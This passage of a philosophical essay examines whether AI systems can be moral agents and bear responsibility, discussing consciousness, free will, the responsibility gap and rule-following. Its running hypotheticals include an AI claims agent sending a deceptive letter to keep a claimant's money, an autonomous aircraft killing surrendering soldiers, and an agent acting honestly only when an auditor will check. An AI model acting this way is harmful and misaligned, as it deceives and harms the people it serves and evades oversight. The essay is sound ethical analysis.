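| Do the same in a similar case | It hears only that the deadline message is wrong, and identifies the false date |

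The similar cases matter most, because an agent that had only memorised an explanation of the first letter would fail them. All six are abilities to reason and apply concepts, and Semler argues that none requires consciousness.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's account is too narrow and cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. Semler replies that Sliwa herself allows for several ways to gain such understanding, including feeling. A nonconscious agent would have to use the others, and Semler concedes that this might make its understanding less rich.

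Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, says that an unconscious caring robot could follow the rules of good care without having "a clue" why they are good. People know from experience how much suffering rudeness causes, and they can use that knowledge to revise the morals they inherited. But Bernáth accepts that such a robot might make proper decisions in complex situations. If it also had all six of Hills's abilities, it could explain what is wrong with humiliating a patient and recognise a form of humiliation that nobody had warned it about. It would lack first-hand knowledge of suffering, but it would be an exaggeration to say that it had no clue.

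### The zombie and the psychopath

Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone. The zombie knows it did wrong, and can explain why it acted as it did and what was wrong with the act. It might offer to pay for the victim's injuries. But it doesn't know what being hurt feels like, and Semler doubts that this should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz thinks the idea of a zombie as a moral agent is incoherent.

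The zombie case cannot settle the matter by itself. A zombie functions exactly as a human does, so it has moral understanding if such understanding depends only on how a mind functions, but lacks it by definition if understanding consists partly of experience. Still, Véliz has to accept that if a human and a zombie committed the same crime, gave the same full and accurate account of why it was wrong, and offered the same compensation, only the human would be to blame.

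Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show no real remorse. She cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

Elisa Aaltola makes a related argument by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. She distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which means feeling it too. According to the evidence she uses, psychopaths have much cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people. Since autistic people are capable of moral judgment, she concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy.

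Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but not act on it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fail to be moral agents for another reason, since many have trouble governing their behaviour rationally.

Psychopaths are weak evidence for either side because they are conscious. Véliz accepts that they are conscious and says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient. She adds that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be, so a shortage of feeling might explain their behaviour. But psychopaths have blunted feelings and several other impairments, so we can't infer from them how an agent with no feelings and no other impairment would behave.

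### Whether an agent needs some experience of pain

Véliz says that to understand someone's pain we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but we need not have felt that particular kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This is the most serious objection to Semler, because it allows for the ordinary cases in which people understand experiences they have never had.

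Semler answers that our own experience helps less than we suppose. Ordinary sadness does not tell someone what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. People can see why being a refugee matters morally without having been one, and why hurting an octopus is wrong without being able to imagine how its pain feels.

Everyone in these examples is conscious, as Semler admits. We may not learn from sadness what depression is like, but we may learn that depression feels bad. We may likewise learn from our own pain that an octopus's pain feels bad. The examples show that we don't need closely matching experience, which Véliz had already granted.

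Semler then asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt pain would help an agent understand morality more generally.

Pain is bad largely because of how it feels, so an agent that has never felt anything may not understand why hitting people is wrong, even if it can explain that hitting hurts. It may be like someone who has never found anything funny but has studied audiences for years. He can say which jokes work and predict whether a new one will, but we might hesitate to say that he understands why a joke is funny.

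The second question is harder for Véliz's side. The slow-leak letter is wrong because it deceives the claimant and keeps money that belongs to her. It would be wrong even if she never found out and was too rich to miss the money. An agent doesn't need to have felt pain to understand that, or what is wrong with rigging an election. The objection therefore shows at most that a nonconscious agent would understand some wrongs, mainly cruelty, less well than others. People also understand some wrongs less well than others, and we don't usually conclude that they aren't moral agents.

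Véliz also has an argument about caring that doesn't depend on what the agent understands. She quotes David Shoemaker's view that without emotions we would have no capacity to care, and all our options would be "on an equal footing". As a claim about choosing, this is false, because a chess program ranks its moves without feeling anything. Véliz would reply that ranking options is not caring about them. Semler thinks a nonconscious agent could still want other people to be well off and act on that desire. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure.

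The disagreement is about what a desire is, and both sides draw on David Hume. Véliz follows him in holding that beliefs never move us to act without passions, which she takes to be felt. The modern Humean theory that Semler uses also requires a desire as well as a belief for action, but it defines a desire by its function. If that theory is right, the claims agent could in principle want the woman to get her money. But if wanting something requires having feelings about whether it happens, then no zombie or unconscious machine wants anything.

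### Blame without guilt

Himma's point about pride and shame is also relevant to responsibility. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. Building on this, Bernáth argues that blame is meant to change people by making them feel painful emotions such as guilt. An unconscious being can't feel these emotions, so it can't be a proper target of blame. Bernáth defines a responsible agent as one that can be a proper target of blame, so on his account an unconscious being can't be responsible.

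Bernáth imagines blaming a woman who agrees that she did wrong, accepts that you have good reason to be angry and promises to do better, but feels nothing at all. He thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point. Perhaps you would, but you would hardly decide that she wasn't responsible for what she did. You could still ask her to explain herself and repair the damage. Semler similarly holds that praising a nonconscious agent to make it happy would be pointless, but that it could still deserve the praise.

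Others reject the consciousness requirement for a more drastic reason. Bernáth quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage, who argues that physical events have only physical causes, so intentions and free will as we experience them make no difference to what people do. If so, it is unclear why we should hold only humans responsible. But an experience can matter morally even if it has no effects, since inflicting pain would be wrong even if pain caused nothing.

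Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that there could be one is partly speculative. Her argument also leaves open whether *human* moral agency requires emotion. She expects resistance from anyone who explains responsibility in terms of emotions, as Shoemaker and P. F. Strawson do. If they find it absurd that a machine without feelings could be responsible, they might even take her argument as a reason to prefer their own theories.

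Semler says she has shown that the philosophers' robot would be a moral agent, or has at least shifted the burden of proof. On the weaker reading, her opponents must explain why a nonconscious agent doesn't properly meet her four conditions, or name a further capacity that it lacks. Bernáth puts the burden on anyone who denies the link between blame and painful emotion, which he considers so intuitive that denying it requires a strong argument. This disagreement over the burden of proof doesn't settle whether a moral agent must be conscious. Semler has a good case that moral concepts and Hills's six abilities do not require feeling, but she has not shown that a being could care about anything without it.

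Rousse suggests a further capacity, though not as a reply to her. He thinks moral agency depends on reflective self-consciousness, the ability to make up one's own mind and answer for the result. A cat has experiences and expects food when it hears a tin opener, but it can't ask whether that expectation is justified. A person who judges that a food truck is closed commits herself to a claim. She keeps to it over time, notices evidence against it, withdraws it if she was wrong, and can explain herself to others.

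Rousse regards this as a capacity of beings that have experiences. But one can describe what such a being does, from making a claim to withdrawing it, without mentioning how any of it feels. To support the second premise, someone would have to show that an unconscious system could not do the same things. The example of the cat also shows that having experiences would not be enough to make a machine a moral agent.

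Other recent work has not settled the question. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI system could have a morality of its own in a functional sense, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which considers personhood for AI systems that feel nothing, cites Semler alongside several writers who think such systems could have moral standing.

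### Agents that are not patients

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, and if only conscious beings can be moral patients, that assumption is false. A machine could then have duties to us while we had none to it. The insurer could hold the claims agent responsible for cheating a customer and then delete it without wronging it.

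But moral patients may not have to be conscious. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) doubt that wellbeing requires consciousness. A person's life seems to go worse if her friends secretly despise her, even if this never affects her experience. If wellbeing can change without any change in experience, it is unclear why a being must have experiences to have any wellbeing at all. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several other features that might make a nonconscious system a moral patient, including desires, agency and the potential to perfect its own capacities.

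Semler's nonconscious agent can act for moral reasons because it has desires, such as the desire to do what is right. On some theories of wellbeing, getting what you want is good for you, so the desires that make the machine a moral agent could also make it a moral patient. Someone who thinks a machine could be an agent without being a patient would have to reject those theories, or argue that satisfying a desire for other people's good does not count towards one's own.

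*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a conscious system might not be a moral patient either, if none of its experiences were pleasant or unpleasant.

Even a genuine moral agent may be the wrong one to make some decisions. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and equally able to make moral decisions, we have no reason to prefer one over the other. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler argues that the same is not true of a human doctor and an equally able machine. She assumes that the machine is not a moral patient and cannot feel emotions, and argues that these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility. For example, an insurer may not need a conscious agent to calculate what it owes for a flooded kitchen. But a customer it has lied to may want an apology from someone who regrets the lie, and a machine without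 feelings could be responsible for the lie but unable to regret it.

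## Whether a machine can act for its own reasons and answer for its acts

An apology for a lie means little if the lie was someone else's. A customer who learns that the claims agent deceived her may feel that the lie was really the insurer's or the software company's, because the agent had only the purposes that people gave it. Philosophers have argued from this that machines cannot be moral agents, whether or not they feel anything.

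### Purposes borrowed from designers and users

A well-known version appears in Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006). On the traditional account that she uses, behaviour is an action if it meets five conditions. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. It does something outwardly, the internal state causes what it does, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers meet all of these except the first. For example, a program might send the signal that turns off a patient's life support. Her argument is about what goes on inside the machine:

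1. A moral agent's actions come from mental states, one of which is an intention to act.
2. An intention to act comes from the agent's freedom.
3. Computers have no mental states, and even if we described their states as mental, they would have no intentions that come from freedom.
4. Therefore, computers are not moral agents.

Johnson shows what freedom adds by imagining John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun, but only John shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to John's free choice, and admits that this is "somewhat mysterious".

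Johnson does think that computers are directed at results in a way that sticks and stones are not, because designers build them to respond to certain inputs and users supply the inputs. A landmine is a simple case. If a child steps on one years after a battle, nobody helps it explode and nobody meant to kill that child, but the purposes of the designer and the soldiers explain why it was there and why it went off. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways to break in, because it learns in the way its designer intended. She therefore calls computers moral entities, meaning parts of human action whose design deserves moral scrutiny. She fears that treating software as an independent agent will make us overlook the people who could have built it differently.

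This describes the claims agent well when the insurer has ordered the dishonest letter. But it doesn't show that the agent couldn't share the blame, since a manager and a clerk can both be to blame for one letter. Johnson's argument about freedom is also too weak to support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents, because she says we have no way of knowing whether machines whose behaviour is not fully determined are undetermined in the way humans are.

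John and Jack are also a strange model of freedom. If they are alike in everything they believe and want, nothing about John explains why he fired, and the shooting looks more like bad luck than a choice. Compatibilists, who think a choice can be both determined and free, avoid this problem. On a common version of their view, John acted freely if he was responsive to reasons and can regard the act as his own. A machine would not need uncaused choices to meet that standard.

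### Where people get their purposes

People also get many of their purposes from elsewhere. Evolution gave us hunger and a fondness for children, and our parents supplied much of the rest. We still consider a woman's honesty her own if her parents raised her to be honest.

Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, tries to explain why machines are different. She is responding to the philosopher John Sullins, who compared robots to guide dogs, which we praise along with their trainers. Balogh accepts that a guide dog has a share of moral responsibility, but denies that a robot does. She argues that a trainer works on a nature the dog already had, whereas people make every part of a robot and set up any learning it does. Engineers also plainly intend something when they build a robot, while nobody can show that evolution intended anything when it shaped the dog.

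It is odd to make responsibility depend on whether someone designed the agent on purpose. Balogh is willing to hold the dog responsible as long as nobody has shown that a higher power deliberately designed it. By the same reasoning, a proof that God designed human beings would excuse every murderer. Similarly, we might blame a woman less for stealing if her parents trained her to pick pockets from the age of five, because she had little chance to learn anything else. But we should make the same allowance if they had made her a thief unintentionally, through neglect.

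It matters more that she can later meet honest people, come to dislike what she does, and give it up for good. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* sets a similar condition, that an agent has what the paper calls robust free will only if it can revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. The paper holds that no current system can do this, and that doing so requires consciousness. Someone could accept the condition but reject the claim about consciousness.

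This improves the argument from borrowed purposes. A language-model agent's purposes are borrowed in the sense that its developers control whether it keeps them. Companies now build these systems this way, but they could build them differently. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* goes further and argues that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are engineered. The pickpocket example suggests that a deliberate origin does not by itself rule out autonomy.

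### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies a related argument to language models. Joseph Keshet, who works in electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Israel, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
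3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, nobody can properly hold language models morally responsible.

Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, and the friend can ask her to defend it. If she hurts him during an epileptic seizure, she has nothing to defend. A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the one who has it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard means something by it, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but not made a mistake. Keshet calls this derived intentionality and thinks it is the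 only kind a language model has.

"Sampling" in the title means drawing each next word at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The same file can therefore produce an honest letter on one run and a dishonest one on the next. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the output harder to predict but does not make it anyone's choice.

He is right about randomness, but operators can switch it off by having the model always take the most probable word, so randomness can't determine whether a model chooses. What sets the probabilities matters more. Suppose the claims agent would pay in 10 runs out of 100 without the plumber's report and in 98 with it. The remaining randomness is no more a choice than a hand tremor is, but the agent would pay in 88 more runs because of the report, which is a good reason to pay.

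Keshet's case against intrinsic intentionality relies partly on how models learn. He says they learn statistical patterns in language rather than meaning, and cites John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them. He also says that models learn from human text, not from their own output, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own sampled output. An agent may learn this way from its program crashing. So its outputs reflect more than patterns in human writing, though this doesn't prove that a crash means anything to it.

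### Keshet's answers to his critics

One of the four objections Keshet discusses appeals to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. When we take this stance, we might predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win. Dennett thinks that if such predictions succeed reliably and in enough detail, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters. Keshet replies that the stance is a way of predicting behaviour and cannot show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. But Dennett denies that there is any further fact about whether they do, so this reply restates the disagreement. To answer him, Keshet would have to name something that intrinsic intentionality explains and the stance leaves out.

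Functionalists identify a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Keshet objects that two systems could have the same inputs and outputs even though only one of them means anything by its words. That would be a problem for a view based only on behaviour, but functionalists also consider what happens between input and output.

His answer to compatibilism is more promising, because he accepts that free will does not require indeterminism. He thinks language models also fail the compatibilist's conditions, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. But behaviour that follows statistical correlations can also respond to reasons. When a human claims handler reads the plumber's report, a scientist might describe the firing of her brain cells statistically, but nobody would conclude that she ignored the report. Evidence that the claims agent's decisions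 follow irrelevant features of the file, however, would count against it.

The remaining objection is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one conversation that people should keep promises, and in another justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. The claim that models lack this capacity is too strong, because a current model can usually spot the conflict and qualify one of the statements if a user shows it both.

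Keshet identifies a real difference between a model and a person, though. Suppose the claims agent promises a customer her money by Friday. If a new copy opens the file on Saturday and finds no record of the promise, it won't treat the promise as binding. If there is a record, the new copy may pay her and apologise for the delay. But then the promise looks like the insurer's, and each copy of the agent resembles a clerk honouring a colleague's promise.

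List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a more generous view of machine freedom. Building on Dennett, List argues that we should ask whether the best explanation of what a system does treats it as an agent with goals, a choice between alternatives and control over its actions, rather than look for a mysterious property, indeterministic algorithms or unpredictability. The philosopher Frank Martela applied this approach to two agents built on language models and concluded that they met all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. The claims agent would plausibly meet them too, since it can send the letter or hold it back, and what it does depends on what it concludes about the claim.

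But a fox choosing between two henhouses might also have free will in this sense, and a fox is not a moral agent. Martela himself says that AI still needs a moral compass. List's conditions can be used to answer the objection that a machine never really chooses, but they don't show that it can choose for moral reasons.

### The responsibility gap

If a machine can't answer for a harm, we would normally hold its makers or users responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this may be unjust when the machine can learn. He says we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, we can usually tell who had control. For example, someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible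 if the candle explodes.

A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records what the ground it crosses looks like and how hard it was to cross, and later drives into a hole. The operator didn't tell it to, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so the maker can't treat each one as a defect to remove. Matthias thinks we won't give up such machines because nothing simpler can do their work, so we face harms for which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

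But a company that can't predict a particular error may still be able to foresee errors of that kind. The lift company can't know which passenger will wait half an hour, but it can find out roughly how often someone will. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not guarantee that this one will. That is true, but people routinely use statistics to decide whether a risk is acceptable. We blame a doctor who ignored a drug's high rate of bad reactions, even though she couldn't have predicted which patient would have one. Matthias concedes that the lift company might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings.

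The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests. It exists when the people involved took reasonable care, the risk was worth taking, and the harm happened anyway. We already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as Matthias's example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Learning machines add accidents that look like wrongdoing. If the claims agent invents the slow-leak letter by itself, someone has lost her money to what looks like a deliberate lie, and it seems wrong to treat that as nobody's fault.

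### Whether anyone could punish a machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a much worse case. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knew they were surrendering and may have calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whom to try instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer resembles someone who fires long-range artillery and accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. That leaves the machine, and he argues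 that it can't be responsible either:

1. We can hold something morally responsible only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding it.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless the one we punish suffers.
3. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer in a way that matters morally.
4. Therefore, we cannot hold such machines morally responsible.

An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, and the victims' relatives might feel better. Sparrow thinks this would be real punishment only if we would owe the robot compensation on learning it was innocent. But such a robot would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier. He also thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

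Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. The comparison counts against his claim about the officer. We blame commanders who send children into battle, partly because the children can't be responsible for whom they kill. An officer doesn't control an autonomous weapon's decisions after launch, but he does control whether to launch it. Sparrow could reply that this makes the officer responsible for taking a risk and not for the massacre. If the officer had good evidence that the weapon was safe, he may deserve little blame even though many people died.

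Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering and doesn't defend the assumption at length. Cogley rejects Sparrow's conclusion in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. If punishment is partly a way of condemning an act and getting the wrongdoer to change, a machine that could understand the criticism and change its conduct might be punishable even if it couldn't suffer. But developers don't have to persuade current language models to change. They can retrain them, which is closer to repair than to punishment.

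### One accident and four kinds of responsibility

One of Matthias's examples shows how broad the word "responsible" is. In 1999, Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog that could learn new movements. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping uses less battery power. While galloping around a flat, it runs into a small child and injures him.

Anything that contributed to the injury is a *cause* of it, and even a loose roof tile can be one. Someone is *answerable* for the injury if others can rightly demand an explanation and a response from them, though a good explanation may clear them completely. Someone is *blameworthy* if they did wrong without an adequate excuse, and *legally liable* if they owe compensation or face a penalty under the law, which varies between countries.

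| | Cause? | Answerable? | Blameworthy? | Legally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog | Yes | No, it can't explain or justify anything | No | No |
| Manufacturer | Yes, it built a robot that could change its gait | Yes, for its design and testing | Only if it ignored a danger it should have foreseen | Possibly, even if it was careful |
| Parents | Yes, they switched it on | Yes, for how they supervised it | Only if they were careless | Possibly, if they were careless |

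If the manufacturer's testers saw the robot gallop and sold it anyway, there is no gap, because the manufacturer is to blame. If no reasonable test would have revealed the galloping, perhaps nobody is to blame. Even then, the child's family may get compensation, since many legal systems make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is, because the law can decide who pays even when nobody deserves blame.

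One answer in the table would be different for the claims agent. Unlike the robot dog, it can tell a cheated customer why it sent the letter, listen to her objection and reverse the decision. That makes it at least partly answerable, if its explanation matches what led it to send the letter. It doesn't follow that the agent is blameworthy, and the insurer would still have to pay compensation.

### Whether people blame machines

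Psychologists have found that many people blame machines that cause harm. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what makes people see a machine as a moral agent. Few of the studies measured this directly, because researchers had only recently developed a way to do so, so the review also included indirect signs such as blame. It found that people more readily see moral agency in machines that behave like humans. The machine's appearance, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military one, may also matter. Overall, people seem to credit machines with an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency.

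Individual experiments suggest what "partial" might mean. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 26 entities and judged a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. In *AI in the Sky*, people considered a choice about whether to launch a missile at terrorists and risk killing a child. Seventy-two per cent were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI that faced this choice, but only 51 per cent about an autonomous drone.

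The results also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it.

Even if the results agreed, they would not show whether any machine deserves blame. The communication researcher Jaime Banks developed a scale for perceived moral agency, and the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) quotes her definition of it as something people attribute to a machine "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, which shows how the courts assigned blame but not whether the pigs deserved it. A company could also give its software a more human voice without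 changing how the software makes decisions. If people then blamed the software more, they would be responding to the voice, which has no bearing on what the software deserves.

Some philosophers would say that this separates blame from responsibility too sharply. P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment. But people can resent someone by mistake, and they stop when they learn that the man who stepped on their foot had been pushed. So a machine would not become responsible just because enough people resented it. We would still have to find out what the machine is like and why it acted.

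Misplaced blame can also protect the people who are at fault. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, describes experiments in which people who blamed one party more blamed the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind, and considers whether this makes the AI a scapegoat. An insurer that gives its AI claims agent a name and a warm voice might therefore draw some of the customers' anger away from the managers who told the agent to lie.

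## Whether machines can make ethical judgments

A customer who blames the claims agent for lying to her assumes that it could have known better. It could have only if it has some moral competence, the ability to reach sound moral judgments based on the considerations that matter. Some philosophers have argued that no machine can have this ability, because ethics goes beyond any set of rules and machines only follow rules. Other researchers have given language models moral problems and graded their answers.

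### Moral judgment and rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published the argument from rules in 2015, in a paper on weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted an objection that engineers could never remove, unlike complaints about poor sensors. In outline, they argue:

1. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of rules.
2. Machines can only follow rules that people have written for them.
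3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the first claim they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell. John Danaher, who discussed the paper on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), quotes McDowell's view that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose the insurer tells its agent never to mislead a caller. The claimant's violent ex-husband then phones, pretending to be her brother, and asks where she is staying while builders repair her kitchen. The insurer can add an exception for dangerous callers, but the agent then has to work out which callers are dangerous, and the rule doesn't include a way to do that.

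Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and denies that good moral judgment uses general principles at all. People who accept general principles can still agree with McDowell. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought a single principle underlay all of morality, but he still held that practical rules need exceptions. McDowell's claim is plausible as long as a "rule" means something a person can read and apply without using judgment.

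### Learning from examples

Purves and colleagues briefly defended the claim that machines only follow written rules. They cited Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, who argued that no list of instructions could capture the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. Danaher replied that a programmer can instead write a procedure for learning and let the machine infer its own principles from many sample cases. Developers now build the leading language models roughly this way. The claims agent might treat the caller with suspicion even though nobody wrote a rule about ex-husbands.

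A defender of the argument could point out that a computer still follows exact rules of arithmetic at every step, but the argument was about rules of morality. If exact rules at a lower level ruled out judgment, people might not be able to judge either. Seo and Thorson claim in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that humans and today's AI both satisfy the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate anything that computes. We can reject this claim about humans, but then the case against machines depends on a theory of the human mind as well as on the nature of ethics.

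A better reply is that a trained network is a kind of list, because someone could print out its billions of settings. If the printout counts as a set of rules, then machines do only follow rules, but we can no longer assume that rules cannot capture moral judgment, and we would have to see how well the network judges. If the printout doesn't count, because nobody could read and apply it, then the network is not following written moral rules. The argument works only if it uses "rule" in two different senses.

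Some other subjects, like ethics, are hard to reduce to written rules. Cogley notes that a military robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants to be useful at all. Nobody can write a complete rule for doing that or for recognising a friend's face, but machines learned to recognise faces from examples.

A different worry about learning from examples is that the machine will learn whatever moral outlook the examples contain. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, took 680 dilemmas on which people had disagreed, each with two options. They had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 write a worked answer to each dilemma from three points of view: utilitarian (produce the most good), deontological (fulfil your obligations) and virtue-based (act as a person of good character would). They then trained a much smaller model to reason from one chosen point of view and tested it on dilemmas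 it had not seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with the chosen view rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian view and 0.450 for the deontological one.

The score compares agreement with each view to agreement with the other two, so it can exaggerate a modest change in the decisions. Still, the small model learned a way of reasoning from cases and applied it to new ones, which should be impossible if the argument from rules is right. The experiment doesn't show that the model could judge which view was better, because it would have learned either one just as easily.

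### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a separate argument that would apply even to a machine that always made the right decision. They ask us to consider a racist soldier who goes to war out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group but kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the same laws but is unmoved by any moral reason. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, even if they never shot the wrong person. The argument can be put like this:

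1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have a certain attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines cannot have such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, however good their decisions are.

Purves and colleagues don't think this objection justifies an absolute ban. The objection always remains, but it could be outweighed if a machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

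Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. The claims agent makes an empirical mistake if it misreads the plumber's report, a moral mistake if it reads the report correctly but decides that deceiving the claimant is fine, and a practical mistake if it approves her claim but pays the wrong account. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the extra 150 mistakes to the victims by citing the soldier's good intentions.

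*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* makes a different objection. It argues that, because real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This may be true of a weapon that has no reasons at all, but it is less reassuring about an agent built on a language model, which has learned from the writing of spiteful people as well as kind ones.

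The third premise depends on whether a machine without feelings can have beliefs, which philosophers still dispute. But an agent's reasons matter even to people who don't care about motives for their own sake, because they are evidence of what it will do when circumstances change. Suppose the claims agent pays the woman only because it has worked out that an auditor will read her file. She may not mind why it paid her, but it may not pay the next claimant, whose file no auditor will read.

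### Whether a language model can form a maxim

Immanuel Kant thought the morality of an act depends on its maxim, the principle that joins the act to the agent's reason for it. The maxim behind the slow-leak letter might be "I will tell claimants a false cause of damage so that the company can keep their money." Kant's test is whether one could will that everyone act on the maxim. If every insurer lied this way, claimants would stop believing insurers' letters and the lie would no longer work, so the maxim fails.

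In *Kantian deontology for AI* (2025), the philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu asks whether a machine could use this test. Sanwoolu accepts that no AI system is a moral agent in Kant's sense, because people or training data supply the law it follows. *Ragionamento morale e intelligenza artificiale* (Songhorian, 2025) draws the same contrast between giving oneself a law and receiving it from outside. But Sanwoolu thinks a system can apply moral principles without being a moral agent, just as a small child can learn to tell the truth by copying her parents.

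The main difficulty is that the test works only on a maxim that someone has already formed, and Kant's critics say he never explained how to form one. In Dancy's example, it is wrong to cause someone pain, but perhaps not if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong after all if the court convicted an innocent man. Whether the maxim passes depends on which of these facts it includes. This is McDowell's problem again, because the agent needs judgment before it can use the rule.

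Sanwoolu answers with a reading of Kant in which people revise their maxims as they notice relevant facts. Suppose you have promised to give Toby $5,000. You start with the maxim that you should keep your promises. Then you remember that Toby threatened you. You revise the maxim to say that people may break promises made under duress, and test the new maxim instead.

Sanwoolu thinks that the design of language models provides a functional equivalent of judgment. Today's language models are transformers, networks that weigh the words in a text against each other, whatever their order. This is how a model can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies", where it means untruths, from "lies" in "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to judgment because both require putting something particular into the right general category.

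Working out what a word means is very different from recognizing that a threat cancels a promise. One mechanism may be able to do both, but we can't learn that from a description of it. We have to give the model cases like Toby's and see what it does.

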